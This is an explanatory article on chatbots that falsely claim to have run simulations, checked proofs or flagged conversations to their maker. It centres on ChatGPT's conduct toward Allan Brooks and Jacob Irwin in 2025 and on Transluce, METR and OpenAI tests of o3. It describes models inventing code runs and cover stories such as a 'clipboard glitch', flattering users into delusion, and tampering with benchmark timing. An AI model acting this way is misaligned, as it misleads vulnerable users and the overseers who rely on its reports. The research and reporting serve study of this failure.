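# Chatbots that falsely claim to have tested, verified or reported users' discoveries

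## What a false report of a check is, and what chatbots could do in 2025

In 2025 a number of people came to believe, through long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a scientific or mathematical discovery that was not real (a breakthrough-belief case). In some of these conversations, the chatbot falsely said that it had tested, computed or checked something (a false verification report), or that it had alerted its maker, an expert or an authority (a false escalation report). In a lawsuit by Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks of successful simulations and later said that a conversation was on its way to OpenAI for review.

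An invented example shows why such statements are hard to judge. A user works out a formula for how long the queue at a shop till will grow and asks ChatGPT whether it works. ChatGPT replies that 10,000 simulations confirm the formula, with a match in 98.7% of them. The model may have written a short program that a computer then ran to produce that figure. Or it may have written the sentence without anything being run, in which case 98.7 is just the sort of number that tends to follow such words. The user sees the same reply either way, and a fast reply doesn't show that the simulations were skipped, because a computer can simulate 10,000 small queues in seconds.

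### How a chatbot produces text and calls a tool

ChatGPT runs on a language model, which takes in the whole conversation so far as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply. ChatGPT writes a sentence about 10,000 simulations the same way it writes one about the capital of France, and no step in this process checks whether any simulation exists.

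A tool call is how a model gets something done outside the text. It is a structured request that makes other software run and return a real result. The steps are these:

1. The developer places a description of the available tools in the conversation, usually out of the user's sight.
2. Where a tool would help, the model writes a request in a fixed format instead of prose: the name of the tool and, for Python (a programming language), the code to run.
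3. The software around the model recognises the format, pauses the writing and sends the code to a separate computer.
4. That computer runs the code, and the software inserts whatever the code printed, or the error message, into the conversation.
5. The model goes on writing, now with the output as part of its text.

The loop can repeat, and Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* describes the model reading the output and rewriting the code when a run fails. The software can also keep an execution record, a log of what ran and what came back. Because the software writes this log, not the model, an invented run leaves no entry in it.

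Whether a model requests a run or only writes that it has run something depends on which tokens are likely to come next. If it only writes the claim, nothing runs. A model can also print a whole program in its reply, with believable output underneath, when no computer has executed any of it. Even after a real run, the model's prose can misstate the result.

ChatGPT did show users when it had run code. According to MLJAR's *ChatGPT for Advanced Data Analysis in Python notebook*, a software vendor's blog post, a reply based on a real run ends with a small code box that users can click to see the code. The post is undated and ChatGPT's layout changes often, so the box may have looked different at different times. The bigger problem is that users who don't know to expect the box learn nothing from its absence.

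Training determines which continuations are likely. A model first learns from a very large body of text. People then score or compare its replies, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the company uses those predictions to train the model towards replies that score well. One known side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or please the user even when that makes its replies less accurate. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. According to OpenAI, this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company withdrew the update four days later. OpenAI has at times used the term sycophancy more narrowly, for flattery that can feel insincere. The reply about the queue contains no flattery, so it could not be sycophantic in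 that narrower sense, even if the model produced the figure only because it would please the user.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Companies often hide this text from the user or show only a summary. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on April 16, 2025, are reasoning models. GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had that spring, is not, and begins its reply straight away. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety tests of the two models, explains that they can search the web or use Python during their chain of thought. But the chain of thought is still text, so a line in it about running a program doesn't run anything unless a tool call follows.

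### What ChatGPT could do in spring 2025

By 2025, ChatGPT could run Python. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* introduce the feature in July 2023 under the name Code Interpreter, and an entry from May 2024 lists it as working with GPT-4o for paying users. In March 2025 OpenAI extended it to two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and suggested using it to simulate different scenarios. The invented reply about the queue therefore describes something the product could do, and a user could reasonably have believed it.

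The code ran in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from everything else. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) reported OpenAI's statement at the launch that it used "strict network controls" to keep the code off the internet. The 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, still rules out web requests and calls to other companies' software from this environment. Neither document dates from spring 2025, but there is little reason to think that OpenAI lifted the restriction in between. Code in the sandbox could not have written to a professor or tried to attack a live server.

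ChatGPT could also search the web, through a separate tool. Browsing left beta in October 2023, and by April 2025 ChatGPT could use what it had stored about a user to word its queries. Search brings pages into the conversation but does not deliver anything to the people who wrote them.

The evidence about email is less direct. The system card for o3 and o4-mini lists their tools: web browsing, Python, image and file analysis, image generation, canvas (a shared editing window), automations, file search and memory. None of these sends email to a third party. In May 2025 OpenAI added connectors, which let ChatGPT read a user's files on services such as GitHub and Dropbox, but only within deep research, a mode that compiles a long report from many sources. It added Gmail and Outlook on June 4, also for reading only. OpenAI's release notes from those months don't mention a way to send email. This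 is weaker evidence than an explicit denial, but OpenAI probably would have announced such a feature there, since the same page announced a new icon in its mobile app that May. The one exception was that people could build custom versions of ChatGPT with "actions" that call outside services, which ordinary conversations didn't have.

ChatGPT also could not file a report with OpenAI. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, some of them on safety, read the whole of Brooks's conversation. ChatGPT's statements about flagging it were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the ability after he left. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

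The last item is work between messages. In an ordinary chat, the model runs only when a message arrives and stops when its reply ends. Scheduled tasks, which OpenAI released in beta to paying subscribers in January 2025, were a partial exception because they let a user set a reminder or a recurring job for a later time. Deep research could also run for many minutes after a user started it. Neither is the same as a model that keeps working on a proof overnight because it has promised to. Pulse, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 as a preview for its most expensive personal plan, comes closer, since it does research overnight and delivers the results once a day.

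All of these limits are specific to the chatbots of that time. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to an October 27, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Release notes*, users of Apple's iCloud can connect their mail and calendar so that ChatGPT can find emails and change appointments. A chatbot's claim to have acted in the outside world that had to be false in May 2025 may be true today, depending on which tools the user has connected.

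### Five kinds of false report

Different things would have to exist for different reports to be true, so a user would need different ways to discover that they are false.

The kind of false report people most often imagine is of a test that never ran, such as the 98.7% result that no program produced. ChatGPT could have run the test, so its abilities don't show whether it did. The evidence is in the execution record, or in the code box that represents it on screen.

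An empty test is one that did run but was designed so that it could not fail. Suppose the model writes a program that generates queue lengths from the user's own formula, adds a little random noise, and then measures how well the formula fits them. The fit will be excellent whether or not real queues behave that way. The execution record will show a real run and its result, so only someone who reads the code will see the problem. The claim that a test ran is true, but it falsely implies that the test could have failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it tested o3 before release. It asked the model to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timing functions to record a minimal runtime, so a high score no longer showed that the code was fast.

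It is harder to tell whether a chatbot has checked a proof, because checking a proof does not require a tool. A mathematician checks one by reading it. A model can do something similar by writing out each step and assessing whether it follows, and a reasoning model may do this in a chain of thought that the user never sees in full. If a chatbot says a proof is sound without having examined it, that is a false verification report, but the user cannot detect it from the absence of a code box. A claim that a formal proof checker has passed the proof is easier to assess, because a proof checker is a separate program and its use would leave a record.

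Another kind of false report is that the chatbot has contacted someone outside the conversation, such as by sending a draft to a professor or a warning to an agency. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation in spring 2025, no tool could have sent either, so a user who knew that could reject the claim without seeing any record. A model that does have email can contact someone and then misreport the response. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI agents (models that operate software with little supervision) that offered the charity Heifer a tool they had made. Heifer declined it. One of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed. In fact, another of the AI models had run the test.

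The last kind is a false escalation report in which the chatbot claims to have flagged the conversation to its own maker. This kind is confusing because companies do run classifiers, programs that automatically scan conversations for signs of trouble. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that they weren't connected to the rest of its safety process. Classifiers work separately from the chatbot, so even if one had flagged the conversation, ChatGPT's statement that it had submitted a report itself would still have been false.

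A promise of work in progress is a borderline case. For example, a chatbot may tell a user that it is running the full analysis now and that results will be ready in two hours. The promise of results is about the future, and it might be no worse than a plan that nobody carries out. But the claim that the analysis is running now is about the present, and in spring 2025 it was false outside a scheduled task or a deep research job. If the user returns after two hours and the chatbot presents results, it is reporting a test that never ran.

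### A wrong answer and a false account of the method

Whether a chatbot truthfully reports how it got an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is right. A model asked for 47 times 53 may correctly answer 2,491 but falsely say it used Python. It may also really use Python, make a mistake in the code, and accurately report the wrong result. A user can check the number with a calculator, but to check whether the model used Python, they need the execution record or some knowledge of what the system can do.

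Common measures of error in language models score their answers. OpenAI reports in its system card that o3 gave false information in 33% of cases on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly known answers, compared with 16% for the older o1. Such a score would not count cases where a model answers correctly but makes up how it reached the answer. It also would not count o3's claim, in tests before its release, that it had run code on its own laptop.

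Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Even a correct guess would be a false report if the model presented it as the result of the full procedure. They note that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks that are beyond their abilities. When a model does not show its reasoning, they add, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination (the production of false statements that sound plausible), sycophancy or deliberate deception.

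## What users were told in the 2025 cases

Brooks's case is the best documented of those in which users believed they had made a breakthrough, because Adler has read the whole conversation and Brooks's lawyers have published parts of it with dates and times. The published messages are taken from the transcript, but the lawyers chose them to support a lawsuit. The complaint also describes some of ChatGPT's statements without quoting them, and those descriptions are allegations. Much of the rest is what Brooks told a journalist from memory months later.

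### Three weeks in May

On the evening of May 6, 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a long magazine profile, gives the fullest chronology of what followed. Brooks recruited staff for construction companies and had not finished high school. He told ChatGPT that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, then suggested that numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. Thirty-six messages after the first question about pi, ChatGPT told him that he had "just pierced the veil". It later named the theory chronoarithmics.

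As Milton and the lawyers describe it, the theory is closer to an image than to mathematics. It does not specify which numbers change, how fast or by what rule, so a test could confirm or refute little of it. ChatGPT moved on to testing anyway. Within two days it had Brooks working on the knapsack problem, a classic puzzle about packing a bag, and by the evening of May 8 it was telling him he had something worth patenting. When he asked what else the theory might apply to, it suggested cryptography.

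ChatGPT also pressed Brooks to take out a paid subscription, which he did. In a message quoted by Tech Justice Law Project, it told him that an upgrade would help with "building tests" and would let them work "almost like lab partners".

The work on cryptography began with simple puzzles. ChatGPT soon claimed that it and Brooks had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and it urged him to warn the authorities. On May 15 he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, enclosing disclosure documents that ChatGPT had prepared. He also messaged cryptographers on LinkedIn, where he now called himself an independent researcher because ChatGPT had told him that people would take him more seriously. Two days later, one expert replied with some puzzles to crack using the theory, the first test that neither Brooks nor ChatGPT controlled.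 The expert then stopped replying, and Milton does not record a result.

Nobody else replied. On May 17 ChatGPT wrote that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable", and Brooks began checking through his curtains for a black van before leaving the house. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him the lack of replies was due to the seriousness of his discoveries. Under that explanation, silence was evidence for the theory, just as an excited reply would have been.

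Brooks and ChatGPT went on to apply the theory to neuroscience and dolphin communication, and ChatGPT declared their collaboration the first recorded framework for artificial general intelligence (a machine mind at least equal to a human one). Near the end, ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space. Brooks then wrote to and phoned astronomers, including Jill Tarter, a former director of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence.

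Brooks's lawyers say he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Milton gives the dates as May 6 to May 24, which is 19 days. According to Nolan, the conversation ran to over a million words.

### Which of the claimed tests ran

Brooks kept asking for proof, and the proofs he received had very different amounts of computation behind them.

Brooks did run code for the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold, given each item's weight and value. ChatGPT suggested that he learn Python and guided him through setting up Google Colab, a service for running Python from a web browser. According to Milton, Brooks's ageing laptop then spent hours processing the code. The code ran outside ChatGPT, where Brooks could watch it, but he had no training in programming and did not know what it was doing.

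The code probably could not have produced evidence against the theory, though only examining the code could confirm this. A fair test would run chronoarithmics and an established method on the same list of items, then compare the value packed and the time taken. ChatGPT's version allowed the weights and values to change over time, which made it a different problem, so a high score would not be an advance on the original one.

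Much less is known about the simulations. Brooks's lawyers allege that he wanted proof and that ChatGPT "ran simulations that worked, according to ChatGPT", but they quote no message and describe no code. The simulations may have been real or, like the 98.7% for the shop queue, invented.

The clearest claim of a specific result came on May 13, when ChatGPT told Brooks, "You've cracked 1024-bit keys," in a message the complaint reproduces in full. Keys of that length are usually RSA keys, and breaking one means splitting a number of about 309 digits into its two prime factors. By May 2025 nobody had publicly done this for a properly generated key, and Brooks, a recruiter using an old laptop, almost certainly hadn't done it either.

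Some code may still have run. According to the same message, Brooks had been debugging syntax and limiting "multiprocessing pools on Windows", a way of spreading a Python program's work across a computer's processor. These details suggest that he was running real code on a home computer. It is easy to write a program that seems to crack a long key. The program can generate the key from a short list of primes and then search the same list, or it can keep the answer in memory from the start. It would succeed every time but pose no threat to bank security. A test that ran but proved nothing is therefore at least as likely here as one that never ran. It is also possible that the code produced some modest output and ChatGPT described it as a broken key.

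There is even less evidence for the larger cryptographic claims. In his LinkedIn messages, Brooks wrote that a system called ChronoCrack had breached standardised post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that ChatGPT hallucinated the code-breaking to give Brooks "proof" of the theory. That is consistent with no test having been run, but Futurism was retelling an earlier newspaper report and does not say whether any program existed. ChatGPT itself could not have attacked a working system, because its sandbox had no internet connection.

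ChatGPT had also told Brooks that their discoveries had passed tests against real benchmarks, the standard problems researchers use to compare methods. This comes from Milton's account of what Brooks later asked Gemini, which includes no message from ChatGPT. The claim about the decoded radio signal is no better supported. ChatGPT could have analysed a recording if Brooks had uploaded one, but Milton mentions neither a recording nor a program, so ChatGPT most likely just wrote that it had found a message.

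StationLM's *Galaxy Brain*, a summary of a podcast episode about the case, credits the mathematician Terence Tao with establishing that the mathematical claims were nonsensical. A one-line summary is weak evidence of an expert's opinion, though nothing else in the case suggests otherwise. The finding also doesn't show what ran on Brooks's laptop, since a program can run without errors and print numbers for a meaningless theory.

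### How ChatGPT answered his doubts

Brooks's lawyers allege that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time. Early on he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". That answer contained only praise, with no reason to think his theory was true.

Brooks had asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and whether the discovery existed only inside their conversation. In its message of May 13, ChatGPT denied this, citing as evidence the cracked keys, the optimisation problems he had solved and the software he had written. It argued that Brooks wouldn't be debugging code if he were only talking to a storytelling engine, and that the code "would still perform" if he ran it elsewhere.

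The argument works by mixing true statements with false ones. Brooks probably had spent late nights fixing errors in code, and he could remember doing it. The debugging showed that the programs were real, which he had no reason to doubt, but it did not show that they tested the theory. He could not judge the one result that would have mattered, the cracked keys. An entirely invented test might have been easier for him to question, because he would have had no memory of working on it.

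Six days later Brooks's brother told him that he seemed to be having some sort of mania. No one else close to Brooks had told him plainly that something was wrong. When Brooks passed on the comment, ChatGPT used the supposed testing to answer it. In a reply that the complaint also reproduces, it told him that his brother hadn't seen how methodically he had worked, and that every claim had come from "testable, repeatable logic". It also cited his requests for peer review and expert opinion as a sign that he was not deluded. He had made those requests, but no expert had confirmed anything.

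### How Gemini helped end the belief

Google's chatbot Gemini made things worse for Brooks before it became what his lawyers describe as the outside voice that told him the truth. According to Milton, Brooks first took the theory to Gemini around the middle of the episode, and Gemini replied that if it were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. It also referred to a mind almost without precedent in human history. Brooks showed the reply to ChatGPT, which agreed with it.

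He realised that his earlier prompts had been leading, so on May 24 he opened a new conversation with Gemini and asked a hypothetical question. He asked how likely it was that he was wrong if he had created a new mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with historic efficiency. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and suggested that ChatGPT was probably mirroring its user's excitement.

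Brooks at first objected that ChatGPT had said their discoveries had been tested against real benchmarks, and asked whether that was false too. Gemini told him that it was. He asked whether ChatGPT was actually running the numbers, and Gemini replied that it could not possibly have solved the cryptographic puzzles it claimed to have solved. He cited the tests first, rather than the compliments, which is some evidence that his belief depended on the tests by then. But this is one man's exchange on one evening, and a person arguing with a sceptic would naturally choose his most factual-sounding point whether or not it mattered most to him.

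Brooks spent half an hour pasting ChatGPT's defenses of the theory into Gemini and Gemini's replies into ChatGPT, until he could no longer believe in the discovery.

Gemini was right about the discovery, but it had no access to ChatGPT's execution records or Brooks's laptop. It inferred that the tests were false because their results were implausible. It also suggested that ChatGPT had only been producing correct-sounding text, although some code had run on Brooks's machine. Gemini gave its second verdict because it was asked a better question, not because it had checked the tests itself. A user who kept asking the leading question might have continued to get answers that mentioned Einstein.

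### The reports to OpenAI that ChatGPT never sent

ChatGPT then reversed itself. On May 24 it apologised, said that it had reinforced a false narrative, and produced documents with names such as "gaslighting log" that set out how it had misled Brooks. These admissions are poor evidence for his lawyers' claim that the product and OpenAI knew what was happening to him. ChatGPT wrote them the same way it had written the earlier claims, by continuing the conversation, and by then Brooks was demanding a confession.

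Brooks now wanted OpenAI to know about the conversation, so that the same thing would not happen to someone else. Adler published his analysis of the episode in October 2025 as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, and the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces long passages from it. The quotations in Adler's analysis come from the transcript of the conversation.

Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks, who had been sceptical all month, asked whether this was true. ChatGPT said that his language of distress automatically set off an internal moderation flag, and that in this conversation it had "triggered that manually as well".

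A few hours later Brooks asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT answered that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The complaint quotes a longer version of this reply, but after a different request, "Prove to me you're self reporting". Brooks may have made both requests. In the longer version, ChatGPT listed the categories of the supposed incident, including psychological harm, unsafe real-world instruction and "false technical validation", and told him that OpenAI's teams would review the session manually.

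When Brooks asked for proof of the report, ChatGPT gave him more detail. A real report would have left a record outside the conversation, such as a case number that OpenAI's staff could look up. ChatGPT had no such record and could only produce text that resembled a safety department's internal writing. The categories it listed in the nonexistent report accurately described its own conduct, including the false technical validation it had given.

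The automatic flag was a plausible part of the lie. When Adler later ran OpenAI's own safety tools over one of Brooks's conversations, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. But OpenAI told Adler that the manual flag was impossible. A user who knew that automatic scanning existed would have found the whole account more believable.

Brooks had stopped believing in his discovery before he asked for the first of these reports, so they played no part in convincing him of it. In them, ChatGPT told him that his complaint had reached OpenAI and that people there were dealing with it. In another message that Milton quotes, ChatGPT wrote, "You are being heard," and added that a real person was reviewing the case. The danger of such messages is that a user who believes a safety team has the full transcript has little reason to write to the company as well.

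Brooks did write to the company. Milton attributes this to caution, while Adler says Brooks had realised that ChatGPT was not going to help him. The false reports did not stop him from writing, so any harm they did him was in the hours he lost and in one more betrayal at the worst moment.

Brooks then tried the real channel, writing to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offering the full transcripts. After some automatic messages, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. Brooks replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team. He received a general message about hallucinations that advised him to give wrong answers a thumbs-down. A support agent later acknowledged that his experience went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors"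 and pointed to a critical failure in the company's safeguards.

For a while, the imaginary review seemed to give Brooks's complaint more attention than the real one did, which helps explain why he might have found ChatGPT's account convincing. ChatGPT described what a responsible company ought to do with such a complaint, and a user would reasonably expect the company to be doing it after its product had just apologised for harming him. Adler therefore recommends that companies stop their chatbots from misleading users about what the chatbots can do, and that they put enough people on support.

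### Jacob Irwin's faster-than-light theory

The other case with quoted messages about testing a supposed breakthrough is that of Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin. He had used ChatGPT for his job since 2023, and in April 2025 he began discussing quantum physics and string theory with it. By May 18 he was telling his mother that he had found a way to travel faster than light, which he called ChronoDrive.

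In Irwin's complaint, Tech Justice Law Project quotes ChatGPT as telling him that his paper held up "shockingly well". ChatGPT wrote that "we hammered it from every angle", listing energy curves, feedback loops and relativistic paradoxes (the contradictions that faster-than-light travel seems to create under Einstein's theory). It said Irwin had patched or explained every concern. In another message it told him that he had "poked every hole you could, and it held". The complaint does not date these transcript excerpts, but the second message must come from before May 24, because it mentions that the paper would be published that day.

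These statements are less clearly false verification reports. ChatGPT did not claim to have run a program, and it gave no figures. If Irwin raised objections and ChatGPT helped him answer them, that exchange could generously be called hammering. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT never questioned the impossible physics in his messages. If they are right, the claim to have tested the theory from every angle was false in substance, because nobody had tried to make it fail. Of the kinds of false report, this is closest to a claim to have checked a proof, because Irwin had no code box to look for.

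Irwin used to write code for a living, and he might well have asked to see the program if ChatGPT had said it ran one. Instead, ChatGPT told him that his theory had survived hard questioning, which left him nothing to ask for. It also credited him with much of that questioning, so doubting the result would have meant doubting his own care.

Irwin exchanged 1,460 messages with ChatGPT over 48 hours on May 21 and 22, published his paper on May 24, his thirtieth birthday, and went to an emergency room with his mother two days later. Between May and August he spent 63 days in hospital. A psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder that was probably driven by his use of AI. It is unclear how much the talk of testing contributed, because the same complaint quotes ChatGPT telling him that he was what historical figures would study, encouraging him to think he could heal his sick grandfather,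 and dismissing his mother's worries. Any of these could have contributed as much.

Irwin's mother later got access to his conversations and asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong. The failures it listed included escalating the narrative, missing signs that he needed help and encouraging him to use it too much. The failures listed in the complaint do not include the claim to have tested the theory. This self-assessment has the same weakness as ChatGPT's confession to Brooks, because ChatGPT gave a plausible list of mistakes to a worried mother who had asked for one.

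### Cases without a quoted report

Other cases superficially resemble these two but include no message in which ChatGPT claims to have tested or reported anything. Two come from the Human Line, a support group that Brooks helps run, and Milton's accounts of both rely on the men's recollections.

Joe Alary, from the Toronto area, believed that a chatbot he called AImee was leading him to a grand unified theory of physics, a single theory covering all the fundamental forces. He spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. When he hired programmers to build on his work, they found that he had been saving over the same file every day, and that it held only meaningless blocks of pseudo-code, text that looks like a program but does not run. Milton quotes no message in which the chatbot told Alary the code worked, and Alary could have assumed that it did. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer,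 proposed a new theory of the Big Bang. In the words quoted, ChatGPT praised him as a visionary but did not claim to have tested the theory.

In a third case, mentioned by Adler, a distressed user believed that he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. Police killed him in April 2025. Adler's description matches Alex Taylor, whose death Nolan reports. Taylor believed that he had met a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had destroyed it, so his case differs from those of users who thought they had made a breakthrough. ChatGPT had no way to pass on his messages, but neither Adler nor Nolan quotes it offering to, and the idea may have been Taylor's own.

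Quoted evidence of false reports in these cases comes mainly from two men's conversations with one model, GPT-4o, in a single month. It is weak evidence of how common such reports were, because outsiders can see few conversations of this kind. Even a Stanford study that used complete transcripts covered only 19 conversations, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

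Brooks and Irwin are both suing OpenAI. Their suits are two of seven that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in California on November 6, 2025. Families of people who died by suicide brought some of the others. False reports of tests are a small part of this litigation. Brooks and Irwin mainly argue that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to flatter users and keep them talking. Brooks cites the invented escalation as another example of deception. He is asking for damages, warning labels and an independent monitor, among other things. He also wants the court to bar ChatGPT from giving false or misleading advice, which would seem to cover false verification reports.

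OpenAI called the matter "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*. Its spokesperson said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm a conversation and guide people to real-world help. When Nolan asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI replied that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress, citing referrals to professionals, stronger safeguards and reminders to take breaks.

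All of these answers are about distress. Nolan had asked about an analysis whose most striking finding was that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent reports to OpenAI, but the published reply does not address that finding. A chatbot could become much better at recognizing users in crisis and still falsely tell a calm user that it has checked a proof or passed on a complaint.

The suits have made only procedural progress since. On February 3, 2026, an order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated Brooks's suit, filed in Los Angeles, with others in San Francisco. Coordination lets one court manage similar cases from different counties, and the order covered twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not yet filed a defence to Brooks's claims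 when Milton's article appeared in March. If his suit reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, his lawyers could ask for OpenAI's execution records from May 2025, which would show whether ChatGPT ever ran the simulations it told him about.

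## Experiments in which models invented their own actions

If an experimenter gives a model no tools, any claim it makes to have run code is false. The experimenter can then find false reports by reading the model's output, without needing execution records.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested an early version of o3 and found that it claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Transluce published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*.

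### o3 without a code tool

Transluce needed far more conversations than its staff could hold by hand, so it had investigator agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the user. The agents talked to o3 and several other OpenAI models and tried to get each one to claim falsely that it had used a code tool. In one version, the agents had to find their own strategies, and they held 400 conversations with each model. In the other, Transluce gave them example strategies, and they held 2,000 conversations with o3 and 500 with each of the other models. A grader scored the false claims of code use from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success for the investigator.

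The agents got o1 and o3-mini, as well as o3, to make false claims. In general, OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did. The study shows that a chatbot can invent a code run and defend it at length, but it is harder to apply to Brooks and Irwin because both were talking to GPT-4o, one of the GPT models.

In 71 transcripts, o3 said that it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. A user who doesn't know that a language model has no laptop might believe this even if they know that the chatbot has no code tool, because a laptop would give it another way to run code.

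### Two invented calculations

In one conversation, the user asked o3 for a random prime number, and o3 supplied one. When the user questioned whether it was really prime, o3 cited overwhelming statistical evidence. Computers usually do test large numbers statistically, and a common method puts the number through a series of random trials. A number that isn't prime passes each trial at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 20 trials is below one in a trillion. o3 then said it had checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and showed what looked like the program's output, including timings.

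The number was divisible by 3. Anyone can check this by hand, because a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Programs that test for primes normally rule out small divisors first, so such a program would have rejected this number almost immediately. A model that writes down random-looking digits could easily produce a number like this, since about one in 170 odd numbers with 150 digits is prime and one in three is divisible by 3.

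When the user pointed out the problem, o3 still claimed to have run the code. It wrote that it had generated a prime but had lost it through a clipboard glitch and typed the number incorrectly. It added that the original was gone because it had already closed the interpreter (the program that runs Python). o3 had no clipboard or interpreter. The claim that the original was gone also headed off the user's obvious next request, which was to see the real prime.

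The other transcript concerns a modular power, which is the remainder left after raising a number to some power and dividing the result by another number. For example, 3 to the power of 4 is 81, and dividing 81 by 7 leaves 4. With large numbers, a computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but a person with a pencil might need hours. o3 gave its answer as 505690622 and said that it had re-verified this in three ways. It withdrew the number only after the user ran the calculation and got 408138267.

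o3 might have attempted some of the arithmetic in its chain of thought, so the first answer could have been an honest mistake. The three checks are harder to excuse. Three methods that worked would all have given 408138267, and three that failed independently would hardly have arrived at the same wrong number. The checks almost certainly never took place. This falsehood was also harder to spot than the one about the prime. Both results have nine digits, and nothing about the wrong one looks suspicious.

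In these conversations, o3 typically invents a result and then a procedure that would have produced it. If the result turns out to be wrong, o3 may also invent an accident to explain the error while still claiming to have followed the procedure. If o3 admits the fabrication at all, it does so late, after evidence that it can't explain away.

Both of these users could check the answer themselves, one just by dividing by 3 and the other by running a well-defined calculation on a computer. Brooks could not check chronoarithmics in either way because the theory was too vague.

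Transluce says that it designed the prompts to elicit false claims, covered a narrow range of requests, and did not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. It also tested o3 without a tool for running Python. o3 had that tool when OpenAI released it in ChatGPT, so many of its claims to have run code there would have been true. Taking a tool away from a model trained to use it may also make false claims more likely.

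### The released model in ordinary use

Users of the released o3 soon described similar behaviour that they had not tried to provoke. Mowshowitz collects several of their accounts in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a blog post from the weeks after the release. When a user called Davidad was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have phoned a café several times to confirm details of how it operates. The whole process had taken eight seconds, which is too short for several phone calls, so in this case the speed of the reply did show that the claim was false.

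Another user, Albert Didriksen, asked about his chances of being moved up from the reserve list for a Fulbright scholarship. o3 answered that around a third of reserve candidates are moved up. When he asked for sources, it cited private chats and in-person question-and-answer sessions. Peter Wildeford found that o3 had added a sentence to a draft email saying that he had done something he had never done or even discussed doing. He counted three clear inventions in about ten hours of use.

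People post such stories because they are striking, so the stories can't show how common the behaviour was. Mowshowitz wrote that o3 didn't seem to lie to him, then added that it had just made things up in answer to a question about summer camps. The stories do show that o3 told people who weren't testing it that it had done things it hadn't, including things no version of ChatGPT could do, such as phoning a café.

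### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI acknowledged the problem that August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reported that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or fabricated prior experiences. The company had tried to train this behavior out of o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for saying so. Some were coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI had disabled a tool, made it return error codes, or deleted something essential from the user's request.

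OpenAI then compared the two models on similar tests. For one, it removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. An honest model has to reply that it can't see an image. The figures below are the shares of replies that the company classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a chart, with the chart removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
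| Coding tasks designed to elicit deception | 47% | 17% |

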